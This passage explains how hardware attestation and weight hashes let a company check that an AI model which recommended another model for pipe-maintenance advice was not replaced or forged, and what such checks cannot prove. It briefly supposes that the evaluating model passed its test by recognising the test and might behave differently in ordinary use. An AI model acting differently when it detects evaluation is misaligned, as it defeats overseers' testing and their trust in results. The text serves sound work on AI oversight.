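| The engineers' test | A's weights, the test and the score |
| A's recommendation | A's weights, the information A received about B, and an answer that names the hash of B's weights |
| Today's advice | B's weights, the company's request and B's answer |

The system checks that A's hash is the same in the first two records and that B's hash is the same in the last two. If the hardware is sound, matching hashes show that nobody replaced A after the engineers tested it, forged A's recommendation, or later swapped B for a cheaper model. If the company still consults A, it can also confirm that A is running the same weights the engineers tested.

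B's advice can be bad even if all the hashes match. The engineers may have tested A on modern plastic pipes, although most of the company's network is old cast iron. A may have done well because it recognised that it was being tested, and the same weights could behave differently in ordinary use. Whoever asked A about B may have shown it only B's successes. The second record contains a hash of that information, so nobody can swap it afterwards, but someone still has to read it and notice what is missing.

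A's assessment of B is also less reliable than the checks in a start-up chain. Sound firmware always gets the right result when it compares a bootloader's digest with the expected one, but A has to judge B, and its judgement can be wrong even if A is exactly the model that the engineers approved.

The company therefore needs evidence about A's judgement that does not come from the hardware. It could compare A's past recommendations with which pipes later burst, or ask engineers who had no part in choosing A to review some of its assessments. Attestation makes this evidence more useful because it shows that the past recommendations came from the same weights and system prompt the company now relies on. If the developer updates A, the hash changes, and the company has to decide how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.
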